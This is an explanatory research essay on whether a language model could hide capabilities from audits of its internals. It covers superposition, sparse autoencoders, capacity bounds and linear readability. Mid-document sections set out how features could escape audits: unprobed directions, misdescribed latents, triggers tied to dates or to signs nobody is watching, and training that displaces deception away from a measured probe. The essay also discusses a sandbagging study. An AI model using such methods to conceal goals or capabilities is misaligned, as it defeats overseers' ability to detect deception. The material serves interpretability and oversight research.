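# Could a trained model hide capabilities in directions auditors never probe?

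## What would it mean for a model to hide something from an audit of its internals?

In an audit of a language model's internals, an auditor tries to learn what the model can do, or what goals it pursues, from the numbers it computes while processing text. Most testing instead relies on the model's answers to evaluators' questions, which may not reveal a capability that the model doesn't show by default. Elicitation (any attempt, by prompting or further training, to make the model show a capability) may fail because nobody tried the right prompt. An auditor who reads the internal numbers hopes to find the capability anyway, but can try only some of the many ways to examine them. A capability or goal is hidden from an audit if the model has it but the auditor's readings give no usable sign of it, whether or not the model intends to hide it.

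### Activations, features and superposition

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token is represented by a list of d numbers called the activation. If d were two or three, you could draw the activation as an arrow on a graph. In large models d is in the thousands, but lengths and angles still make sense, so researchers treat the activation as a vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer reads from one shared activation vector and adds its result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones only through this stream, so it is a natural place for an auditor to look.

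The auditor looks for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's plan, that the activations encode, such as "this text is French". Many features seem to correspond to directions, which are vectors of length one. A feature is linearly represented if its strength is the amount of one such vector present in the activation. A standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the general rule as a weighted sum. If three features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃, where each W is the direction of one feature.

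A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model stores more than d features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose these directions stand for French, program code and recipes. An English recipe then produces an activation of length 1 along the recipe direction. Reading a feature means measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. The recipe reading is 1, and the French and code readings are −½ each, although the text contains neither. Interference is this kind of false reading, which one feature causes in another's readout because their directions overlap.

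In this case, if strengths are never negative, replacing every negative reading with zero gives the correct answer. This works less well for a French recipe, where French and recipe each read ½. If all three features are active at equal strength, the spokes cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading it could distinguish the text from one with none of the features.

Superposition therefore works best when few features are active together. An activation is k-sparse if at most k features are active in it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them despite the interference. The usual measure of overlap in a set of directions is its coherence,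 the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Coherence is ½ for the three spokes, and it can stay low for very large sets in a space of thousands of dimensions.

The direction in which a model writes a feature (the representation vector) can differ from the direction along which a later layer reads it (the readout vector), because a readout tilted away from a nearby feature that is often active picks up less interference. An auditor may know only one of these vectors.

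Cammarata (2026) disputes the standard picture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly.

### How a sparse autoencoder reads an activation

If features outnumber dimensions and nobody knows their directions beforehand, the auditor has to find those directions. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a long learned list of directions. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

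The encoder comes first. It subtracts a fixed offset from the activation x, forms one weighted sum of the entries for each latent, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, the strength of latent i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

where ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero, Wₑ holds the encoder's weights, and the two b's are constants that the SAE learns. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

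x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts. One is the squared difference between the activation and its rebuilt version. The other is a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths. Every active latent adds to this penalty, so training favors sparsity, with each activation explained by few latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. The training uses no feature labels, which are added afterwards.

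The three-spoke example shows what happens when a dictionary lacks an entry. Suppose an SAE has learned all three features. For an English recipe, the encoder computes 1, −½ and −½, the ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Now suppose the SAE has learned only French and code. The same activation gives −½ and −½, both become zero, and the decoder rebuilds nothing. The recipe feature is still in the model at full strength, but no latent responds to it, and it lies entirely in the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

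To use a dictionary, an auditor collects the passages on which a latent is strongest and has a person or another language model describe what they share. According to Bricken and colleagues, a good description lets the auditor watch for the latent while the model runs, work out its contribution to a particular output, or change its strength and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. An auditor with a suspicion can also compare how latents respond to two sets of inputs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared models that deliberately underperform and another team tried to detect them. In a separate analysis of two of the models, the researchers compared the latents that responded most strongly to evaluation questions with those that responded to ordinary instructions.

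### The proposal to establish safety by listing every feature

The hope behind much of this work was to identify and list all of a model's features, not just find individual ones. Elhage and colleagues saw this as the most promising way to gain confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Researchers have since called this approach enumerative safety. Ordinary tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, whereas a complete list would let researchers make claims about every feature, which would also cover dangers that nobody had imagined.

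Superposition makes it hard for an auditor to check every feature. In a network whose features coincide with its neurons, the auditor could go through the neurons one by one, but overlapping directions provide no such ready-made list. The auditor also can't isolate the remaining features by deleting the ones already found. Deleting everything along the French spoke, for example, also removes part of the code and recipe spokes and leaves them on a single line, pointing in opposite directions.

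In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues suggest trying to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, meaning particular chains of computation inside the model. Showing that the model has no deception feature at all would be the wrong goal, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, just as it represents French. Olah (2023) returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* and explained its appeal. Machine learning normally measures averages over familiar data, while a statement such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any seen before. A complete set of features would at least provide something to enumerate over, though Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

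The claim that no feature takes part in the forbidden circuit depends on the auditor's list of features being complete. Suppose the list contains 99 of every 100 features, and none of those takes part. That doesn't make the claim 99% certain, because it now depends on the missing features. The auditor can estimate its probability only by assuming something about them, for example that they resemble the listed ones. That assumption is doubtful, since a feature may be missing precisely because it is rare or faint, or because the model encodes it in an unusual way. Positive findings are much more robust, because one verified latent for a concealed goal is still a discovery however much else the auditor has missed.

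Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. Any such figure also needs a definition, because it could mean the share of directions, inputs or model components that an audit has examined. A high share of one is weak evidence of a high share of the others.

Two of the leading teams have since turned away from full decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, toward work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Reading internals is no less important after this change. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This leaves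 less for an outside observer to read, so monitors that inspect activations are more urgent, though they can also miss things.

### Four ways to stay out of sight

The simplest way for an auditor to miss a feature is to measure only other directions. In three dimensions, someone who measures only how far east and north an object lies learns nothing about its height. When directions overlap, the auditor's measurements usually pick up some of the feature. A feature at 84 degrees to the nearest direction on the auditor's list still registers there at about a tenth of its strength. But ordinary interference can produce readings of that size, so the auditor may have no reason to investigate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that failing to find a clean latent with a sparse autoencoder does not prove that the model lacks the corresponding variable, since the layer, dictionary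 size, sparsity penalty or dataset may be wrong.

A feature can also lie on a listed direction and go unrecognised, because the auditor sees the latent respond but its description is wrong or too vague to raise an alarm. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) concerns a version of this problem in which one explanation describes many features. In the sandbagging study, a latent for refusal was elevated on evaluation questions and absent from the top 20 on ordinary instructions. The researchers thought the detecting team might have taken this as evidence of sandbagging if they had seen it. Another latent never reached the top-activating set, and its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The researchers still disagreed about how much the SAE would have helped. A reply under Nanda's essay suggests that information could also pass unnoticed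 in the exact strengths of latents whose general meaning the auditor has understood.

An audit can probe the right direction and still miss a feature that stays at zero throughout. The feature may activate only on a certain date, a code phrase, or signs that nobody is watching. An SAE learns from recorded activations, so its dictionary won't include a feature that was never active in them. A feature that is merely rare is easier to catch. If it were active on one token in a million, it would appear about 8,000 times in a sample of 8 billion, whereas a feature tied to a long random password would almost certainly not appear at all. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to recent claims that neurons are easy to read by raising the issue of datasets. It also notes that the field was originally meant, in part, to anticipate problems before anyone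 had encountered them.

A model could also store a feature that is not a single direction. For example, it could record a fact by giving two entries of the activation the same sign when the fact is true and opposite signs when it is false. Each entry is positive half the time in either case, and no weighted sum of the two is higher, on average, when the fact is true. A linear readout would not detect the fact, and an SAE would at best spread it over several latents.

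A linear readout can recover a feature poorly even when the feature has a direction. Shi and colleagues place two features on one line, pointing opposite ways, so that the activation equals the first minus the second. When both are rare, a nonlinear readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers each almost perfectly, but the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either, however rare they become. A linear probe is a linear readout trained to detect one named property, and a low score from one is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

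Elhage and colleagues point out that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, which naturally work with directions, and they suspect that nonlinear representations are generally inefficient. This is a reason to expect a model to represent information as directions unless something in training discourages it.

### Overlooked features and displaced ones

How worrying it is when an audit misses a feature depends on why the audit missed it. Auditors miss many features by accident, because they chose a layer, a dictionary size and a set of texts that didn't reveal them. If nothing in the model's training depended on those choices, a second auditor who chooses differently has a fair chance of finding what the first one missed.

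When an audit's readings feed back into training, a model can come to evade the audit without the developer or the model intending it. Suppose a developer measures deception along one direction and penalises the model whenever the reading is high. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, changes them in whatever way lowers the penalty. It could remove the deceptive behaviour, but it could also keep the behaviour and turn the feature toward a direction at right angles to the measured one, or confine the behaviour to inputs the developer never tries. The reading drops to zero in all three cases. Selection can have a similar effect without any penalty if a developer trains several models and keeps whichever one passes the audit.

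The training pressure acted on exactly the features that the audit was meant to catch, so the displaced features are not a random sample of what the auditor missed. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence the harder the developer trained for it. A real model can hide a feature this way only if its activation space has room to store the feature in a direction the auditor doesn't probe, and if later layers can read it there and compute with it. These two conditions don't determine how likely the auditor is to notice the feature.

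## How many nearly separate directions fit in a model's activations?

Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream. If features had to lie at right angles to one another, at most 4,096 would fit, and an auditor who had accounted for every direction would know there were no others. Superposition lets features lie in directions that partly overlap, so the auditor can no longer be sure of this. How many more directions fit depends on how much overlap the model can tolerate.

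### The least overlap any arrangement can have

In 1974 Lloyd Welch proved a lower limit on coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a set, written c from here on. For n directions in d dimensions, with n larger than d,

c² ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

The proof uses a table with n rows and n columns that lists the cosine between every pair of directions. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to n. The table's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches space along certain axes when it acts as a linear map. They also add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of the table's squared entries. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d of the eigenvalues differ from zero. If d numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/d, which happens when all of them are equal. The squared entries add up to at most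 n + n(n − 1)c², since the n diagonal entries are 1 and no other entry is larger than c in absolute value. Therefore n²/d ≤ n + n(n − 1)c², and rearranging this gives the bound.

For three directions in a plane, the bound gives c² ≥ ¼, so the three spokes at 120 degrees, which have a coherence of ½, are the best possible arrangement. At d = 4,096, the bound is strict when the tolerance is very small. With c = 0.01, at most 6,936 directions fit, fewer than twice the 4,096 that fit with no overlap. But as n grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/d and never exceeds it, so the Welch bound places no limit on n once c reaches 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 here.

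Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that a set of directions meets the Welch bound exactly only if it is an equiangular tight frame. In such a set, every pair has the same absolute cosine, and the set covers all axes of the space equally. The Gerzon limit restricts these sets to at most d(d + 1)/2 directions. Multiplying each direction's entries by one another gives a symmetric d-by-d table. When all pairs of directions overlap equally, none of these tables is a weighted sum of the others, and the space of symmetric tables has only d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. The limit is 3 in a plane, which the three spokes reach, and 8,390,656 in 4,096 dimensions. An equiangular tight frame of that size may not exist, and such frames are known only for special combinations of n and d. Larger sets of directions are possible, but they have to overlap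 somewhat more than Welch's minimum.

Large sets of directions are easy to build if we allow slightly more overlap than the minimum. In *Kernelized Linear Attention*, Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026) study how many items a language model's fixed-size memory can keep apart, which is the same packing problem. One construction they describe combines many groups of perpendicular directions, tilted so that directions from different groups overlap by at most a small fixed amount. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives 4,196,352 directions with a coherence of at most 0.022. Raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.022 increases the count from below 7,000 to above 4 million.

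### Random directions and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss argument

Choosing directions at random can produce sets this large if the tolerance is a little higher. When the number of dimensions d is large, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√d. The chance that it exceeds c in size is at most 2(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2), or roughly 2·exp(−dc²/2). A set of n directions contains about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose cosine exceeds c in size is at most about n²·exp(−dc²/2). This is below one if n is below exp(dc²/4), so for a fixed c, the number of random directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

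Writers on superposition usually support this claim with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. The lemma states that any k points, in a space with any number of dimensions, can be mapped linearly into a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to ln(k)/ε², with every squared distance between points changing by at most a fraction ε. If the points are the origin and the tips of k perpendicular axes, the map turns the axes into k nearly perpendicular directions in the smaller space.

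The lemma describes the growth correctly but guarantees very little at the size of real models. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) applies it directly to 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. Even if directions may overlap by up to one third, the lemma guarantees only about 13 of them, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular directions the space already has. With overlap limited to 0.1, the space needs tens of thousands of dimensions before the lemma guarantees more directions than the perpendicular set. The guarantee is weak because the lemma preserves distances among any set of points, which is much harder than finding one set of nearly perpendicular directions.

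Choosing the directions one at a time gives a better guarantee. Start with any direction and rule out every direction that overlaps it by c or more. The excluded directions form two caps on the sphere, one around the chosen direction and one around its opposite. Pick the next direction from outside these caps, exclude its caps as well, and continue until the caps cover the whole sphere. As Ghriss and Chakraborty prove, each pair of caps covers at most a fraction 2(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2) of the sphere. The process can't stop before the caps cover everything, so it must produce at least

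½(1 − c²)^(−(d−1)/2) ≈ ½·exp(dc²/2)

directions. The exponent is twice as large as for a purely random set, because the greedy method never accepts a direction that overlaps an earlier one too much.

### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

The table shows what these arguments give at d = 4,096. Its last column comes from another construction, which the mathematician Ronald DeVore published in 2007 and Ghriss and Chakraborty describe. The 4,096 entries of a vector are arranged in a grid with 64 columns and 64 rows. Each direction has one nonzero entry per column, and its row is determined by a polynomial of degree at most r, calculated in a number system with 64 elements. Two different polynomials agree in at most r columns, so their directions overlap by at most r/64. There are 64^(r+1) such polynomials, each with its own direction.

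| Largest overlap allowed | Random set, no selection (rough) | Greedy guarantee | Polynomial construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹² |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10²³ |

At an overlap of 0.05, the greedy guarantee is useless because the space already has 4,096 perpendicular directions. The last column shows 17 million directions at this overlap, so the problem is a weak proof rather than a lack of room. The guarantee rises to 400 million at an overlap of 0.1 and 2 × 10³⁵ at 0.2. The latter is far more than the number of weights in any model, so the supply of directions is no longer a practical limit.

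The overlap c matters most in this calculation because the exponent contains c². At c = 0.1, doubling the model's width from 4,096 to 8,192 doubles the exponent and raises the greedy guarantee from 4 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Keeping the width at 4,096 and doubling the tolerated overlap to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and raises the guarantee to 2 × 10³⁵. We therefore can't say how many features fit in 4,096 dimensions without specifying an overlap, and reasonable choices give answers from several thousand to more than any model could use.

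### Upper bounds, and how much careful placement gains

The greedy argument and the explicit constructions give lower bounds on how many directions fit. Proving that no more can fit is harder. Mathematicians study this problem using spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere separated by at least a given angle. For most sizes, nobody knows the maximum.

The simplest upper bound compares areas. Each direction and its opposite get a cap on the sphere that extends half the minimum angle allowed between directions. Caps belonging to different directions then can't intersect, so their total area can't exceed that of the sphere. For 4,096 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, Luisto calculated a limit of about 7 × 10⁷¹¹ directions. For an overlap of zero, the same method gives 10⁶¹⁸, although the right answer is 4,096. The bound is far too high because non-intersecting caps in a high-dimensional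 space leave almost all of the sphere uncovered, even when no more caps fit.

One better bound, from Kabatianskii and Levenshtein in 1978, limits the exponent to roughly (dc²/2)·ln(1/c) when c is small and d is very large, compared with dc²/2 from the greedy method. The terms this formula leaves out still matter at a few thousand dimensions, so it isn't reliable for estimating how many nearly separate directions fit in a particular model's activations.

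Noga Alon's rank bound leads to a similar conclusion by extending the proof of Welch's bound. Raising every entry of the table of cosines to a high power leaves the diagonal at 1 and makes the small overlaps negligible, while the number of nonzero eigenvalues grows only to a limited extent. Applying the earlier inequality to the new table shows that a set of n directions with coherence c is either no larger than a constant multiple of d, or needs at least

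d ≥ K·ln(n) / (c²·ln(1/c))

dimensions, where K is a constant. A random set needs about 4·ln(n)/c². As Ghriss and Chakraborty point out, this leaves a gap of only about ln(1/c) between what is necessary and what random directions achieve. For an overlap of 0.1, ln(1/c) is 2.3. They don't turn Alon's bound into a figure for any particular size, because the value of K is unspecified.

Ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions interfere with one another less than 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions. Ten trillion is about one direction for every token in a large model's training text, and 8,192 is the width of Llama 3.1 70B. Each direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.08 for the ten trillion and about 0.16 for the 100,000. The coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two directions in the set, is about 0.12 in the larger space and 0.23 in the smaller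 one. Overlap depends on the number of directions only through its logarithm, so multiplying that number by 100 million raises the overlap less than the roughly elevenfold increase in width lowers it.

The averaged overlap of a random set is close to √(2·ln(n)/d), and solving the greedy formula for c gives almost the same expression. For enormous sets, careful placement doesn't reduce the overlap much, because Alon's bound leaves little room for improvement. For example, the polynomial construction can provide more than ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions at a coherence of 0.067, compared with about 0.12 for a random set, which is a reduction of less than half.

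Placement makes a much larger difference when the number of directions is closer to the number of dimensions. Luisto placed 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, used a computer to gradually push them apart, and reached a coherence of 0.082, compared with about 0.20 for a random set of that size. Ghriss and Chakraborty report that keeping the overlap among 100,000 directions to at most 0.05 takes about 18,400 dimensions with random directions, but only 802 with the tilted groups of perpendicular directions. A modest reduction in overlap can also greatly increase capacity, for the same reason as in the table above. A model trained to reduce interference might therefore fit many more features than a calculation with random directions suggests, if training can find such arrangements.

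### Estimating the tolerated overlap of real models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure the tolerance directly from the embedding matrix, which holds one starting vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Guha computed the cosine between every pair of these vectors in each of dozens of open models. In many models, most of the cosines are near zero, with a longer tail on the positive side that includes pairs of related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat". Guha interprets the cosines near zero as incidental overlap that the model can tolerate, and proposes the mean cosine plus two standard deviations as an estimate of the tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, this estimate is 0.0645.

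Turning the tolerance into a number of directions required a formula. Guha optimised sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions, to make their largest overlap as small as possible, and then fitted curves to the results. The simplest good fit was

n ≤ d·exp(dc²/1.293)

A version with more adjustable constants gave about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. The vocabulary would take up about 64,000 of them, with two directions for each of the 32,000 tokens, one for reading the token in and one for predicting it. Among the models with a tolerance below 0.1, the estimates ranged from about half a million for Microsoft's Phi 2 to 10¹¹ for Llama 3.1 405B, with one outlier at 8 × 10¹⁵.

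The estimate is flawed because it combines two different measures of overlap. The formula applies to the largest overlap in a set, whereas the mean plus two standard deviations is a threshold that most pairs fall below. If the cosines followed a bell curve, about 2% of pairs would exceed it, or more than 11 million of the 512 million pairs in Llama 2's vocabulary. The same mismatch undermines Guha's argument that trained embeddings are packed far more efficiently than random vectors. The argument relies on a formula for random vectors that allows only 277 directions at an overlap of 0.0645, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.031 on Guha's measure, half as much as the trained embeddings.

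The figure of 40 million also depends on extending a curve far beyond the 32,000 vectors used to fit it. The simpler formula matches the optimised sets nearly as well but gives about 2 billion directions for the same model. Although Guha defines capacity as an upper limit on what the geometry allows, 40 million is not that limit, because the polynomial construction has over a billion directions in 4,096 dimensions with a coherence of at most 0.0625. The estimate is better understood as a guess at how many directions this kind of optimisation would find.

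Small changes in the measured tolerance then have huge effects on the estimated capacity. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, but their measured tolerances are 0.0996 and 0.0441. Their estimated capacities are 8 × 10¹⁵ and 4 × 10⁷, so the newer model's estimate is about 200 million times smaller. Guha accepts that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them to compare models, but results like these suggest caution there too. Guha also observes that wider models tend to have lower tolerances and considers whether this reflects a tradeoff that favors stability over capacity. Part of the trend would appear without such a tradeoff, because the same measure falls as 2/√d for random vectors in d dimensions.

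It's also unclear whether we can learn anything about features from embeddings. Guha set aside many models in the survey because their tolerances were above 0.2, where the formula gives meaningless results. Luisto also found high average cosines, 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model. Luisto suggests that most embeddings are combinations of a smaller number of underlying directions. If so, two embeddings overlap because their tokens have something in common, and the underlying directions could overlap much less. Guha describes the step from embeddings to features as a hypothesis, and proposes testing it by measuring overlaps in the activations of later layers.

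These problems don't make space scarce. The explicit constructions fit millions of directions into 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of a few hundredths, and they assume only that the model can tolerate that much overlap. An auditor who has identified a million features in such a model therefore can't conclude that the space is full. Finding how many probes it would take to come close to every possible direction requires a separate calculation.

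### Available directions and directions in use

Coherence is measured between two directions at a time, but a working model has many features active together, and these can cancel, as in the three-spoke example. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the spokes to represent red, green and blue, and show that a dark red and a salmon color can share the same vector. They also show that each vector corresponds to only one color if at most two of the three features are active at once. The number of features a model can read and compute with therefore depends on how many are active at once, as well as on how many directions fit.

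A direction also counts as available whether or not the model uses it. It can hold a hidden capability only if training produces weights that write to it in the right circumstances and later weights that read from it. An untrained network with random weights has as many available directions as a trained network of the same width, but it has no capabilities to hide. Guha makes the same distinction between the directions that could exist and the features a model has learned.

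## How many of those directions could a model read and compute with?

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many features later layers can read. They split the usual idea that models store features as directions into two claims. Under linear representation, the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature. Under linear accessibility, for each feature, some weighted sum of the activation's entries also recovers its strength to within a chosen error. The first can hold without the second, in which case an auditor could miss a feature even after trying every possible linear probe.

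### Representation vectors and readout vectors

Suppose a layer stores m features, with strengths z₁ to zₘ between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are active at once. The model writes feature j along its representation vector aⱼ, so the activation is z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. To read feature i, a later layer multiplies the activation entry by entry with a readout vector bᵢ and adds up the results, an operation written with a dot. This gives

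reading of feature i = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

For an accurate reading, bᵢ·aᵢ should be close to 1 and every other product close to zero. Each feature's readout vector should therefore overlap very little with the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can overlap one another a good deal.

For example, suppose a model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These vectors have a cosine of 0.6, so reading "cat" along its own representation vector gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. The readout vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Both features can therefore be read exactly, although neither readout vector points the same way as its representation vector.

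In an extreme example, Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one long vector to every representation vector and a second long vector to every readout vector. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout vectors. Every feature remains readable, even though its own representation and readout vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. However, this arrangement makes the vectors about three times longer than necessary, and the proof requires a much wider layer. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's representation and readout vectors must nearly coincide.

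An auditor can estimate a feature's representation vector by comparing average activations on texts with and without the feature, or its readout vector by training a linear probe. A sparse autoencoder learns representation vectors in its decoder and readout vectors in its encoder. In the extreme arrangement above, an auditor who measured along the representation vectors would get almost the same reading for every feature.

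### The cost of reading every combination correctly

With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to k·ln(m/k) is enough for a layer to keep all m features readable, whichever k of them are active. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder picks the set of feature strengths with the smallest total size among those that could have produced the activation. For a suitable set of representation vectors, this recovers every k-sparse input exactly.

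Linear decoding needs more dimensions than nonlinear decoding. For m features with k active at once and a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k²·ln m is enough for linear decoding, and that at least a constant times (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width of the layer. But doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width needed for linear decoding, and only about doubles it for nonlinear decoding.

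The proof that k²·ln m dimensions are enough uses the same vector to write and read each feature. If no two directions overlap by more than c, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most k·c. The error is therefore at most ε if c is at most ε/k, and random directions achieve this in about 4k²·ln(m)/ε² dimensions.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover separate readout vectors. Garg and colleagues use Alon's rank bound to show that, if the layer is too narrow, the table of all products bᵢ·aⱼ must contain an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k. One such entry isn't enough to cause a large error, so they apply the bound to every group of about m/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that there are enough pairs for some readout vector to overlap with at least 2k other features. At least k of these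 overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together shifts the reading by more than ε.

If a model has a million features, with 50 active at once, and the largest permitted error is 0.5, the coherence must be at most 0.5/50 = 0.01. Random directions need about 550,000 dimensions to achieve this. That is fewer than two features per dimension, so superposition saves relatively few dimensions. At a width of 4,096, the Welch bound rules out a million directions with coherence this low.

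Using separate vectors for readout doesn't avoid the problem. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the same bound applies to overlaps between readout and representation vectors, provided each readout gives 1 for its own feature. In this example, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0156, so for at least one feature, the 50 largest overlaps add up to 0.78 or more, and some combination of 50 active features produces an error of that size. Shrinking the readout vectors doesn't help, because active features would then read too low.

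### Typical inputs are much easier

These errors require 50 features that all push a reading in the same direction. If the directions and the active features are random, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical error in this case as about √(k/d). For 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the error is √(50/4096) = 0.11, well below the permitted 0.5. On a given token, about three of the million features would read above 0.5 without being active.

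A slightly wider layer removes even these mistakes on most inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a bound which implies that about 7,000 dimensions are enough to keep all million errors below 0.5, with 95% probability, for any given set of 50 active features. Llama 3.1 70B, with 8,192 dimensions, is wide enough. Keeping the errors that small for every set of 50 at once, using random directions, would take almost 80 times as many dimensions as Vompa's bound.

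The worst case for random directions is extremely rare. At a width of 4,096, activating the 50 features that overlap most with a chosen readout would produce an error of about 3.3, or 30 times the typical error. But a million features have about 10²³⁵ possible sets of 50, so a random draw would almost never produce such a set. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap in how many features can be active at once. With random inputs, the limit is on the order of d/ln m features, but guaranteed recovery lowers it to about √d, even when the directions are arranged very regularly. Ignoring constants, these limits are about 300 and 64 in our example.

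Real features are neither independent nor randomly placed. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from released models and sparse autoencoders, and compared each with a random set of the same shape. In every case, it took 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random set before some feature could not, in the worst case, be recovered linearly. The figure of 0.11 is therefore probably somewhat optimistic for a trained model.

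For a model that hides something, the typical case matters more than the worst case, because training rewards good average performance and a model can still work well if it occasionally misreads a feature. The theorems about every combination of features therefore don't rule out a layer of ordinary width holding a million usable features, including some that nobody has found.

If a later layer reads a hidden feature linearly, an auditor who knows the readout vector can read the feature equally well, so interference alone doesn't hide it. In the example, a probe using that vector with a threshold of 0.5 would give about three false alarms per million tokens. But the auditor first has to find the vector, which the model's later layers already use.

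The worst case matters when an auditor wants a guarantee that covers every input. If the auditor's probe overlaps by −0.02 with each of 50 active features, those features together can cancel a reading of 1 from the hidden feature. An overlap of that size is only slightly larger than typical at a width of 4,096. The model could still read the hidden feature if its readout vector differed from the auditor's. Ordinary text is unlikely to produce this combination, but an adversary who chooses the text or trains against the probe could search for it.

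### Features that no linear probe can read

Because of the gap between k and k², a model could hold features that a nonlinear decoder can recover but a linear probe can't. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant to the probe's output and passing the result through an increasing function such as the ReLU doesn't remove this limitation. A neuron in the next layer performs the same kind of operation, so the model can't reliably read such features in one step either. It needs several steps, such as estimating the strongest features, subtracting them, and examining what is left.

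Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out iterative decoding of this kind. Standard sparse autoencoders read features in a single step, so in principle a model could store features more densely than these autoencoders can read. Vompa compared one-step and iterative autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with up to 32 active latents each. Replacing the model's activations with one-step reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100. An autoencoder that repeatedly chose a latent and subtracted its contribution raised the loss by 0.041, but another iterative design raised it by 0.132 after 16 rounds. The results show that the decoding method matters, but they don't show that Qwen hides features from linear probes. Vompa calls the connection to how language models work speculative.

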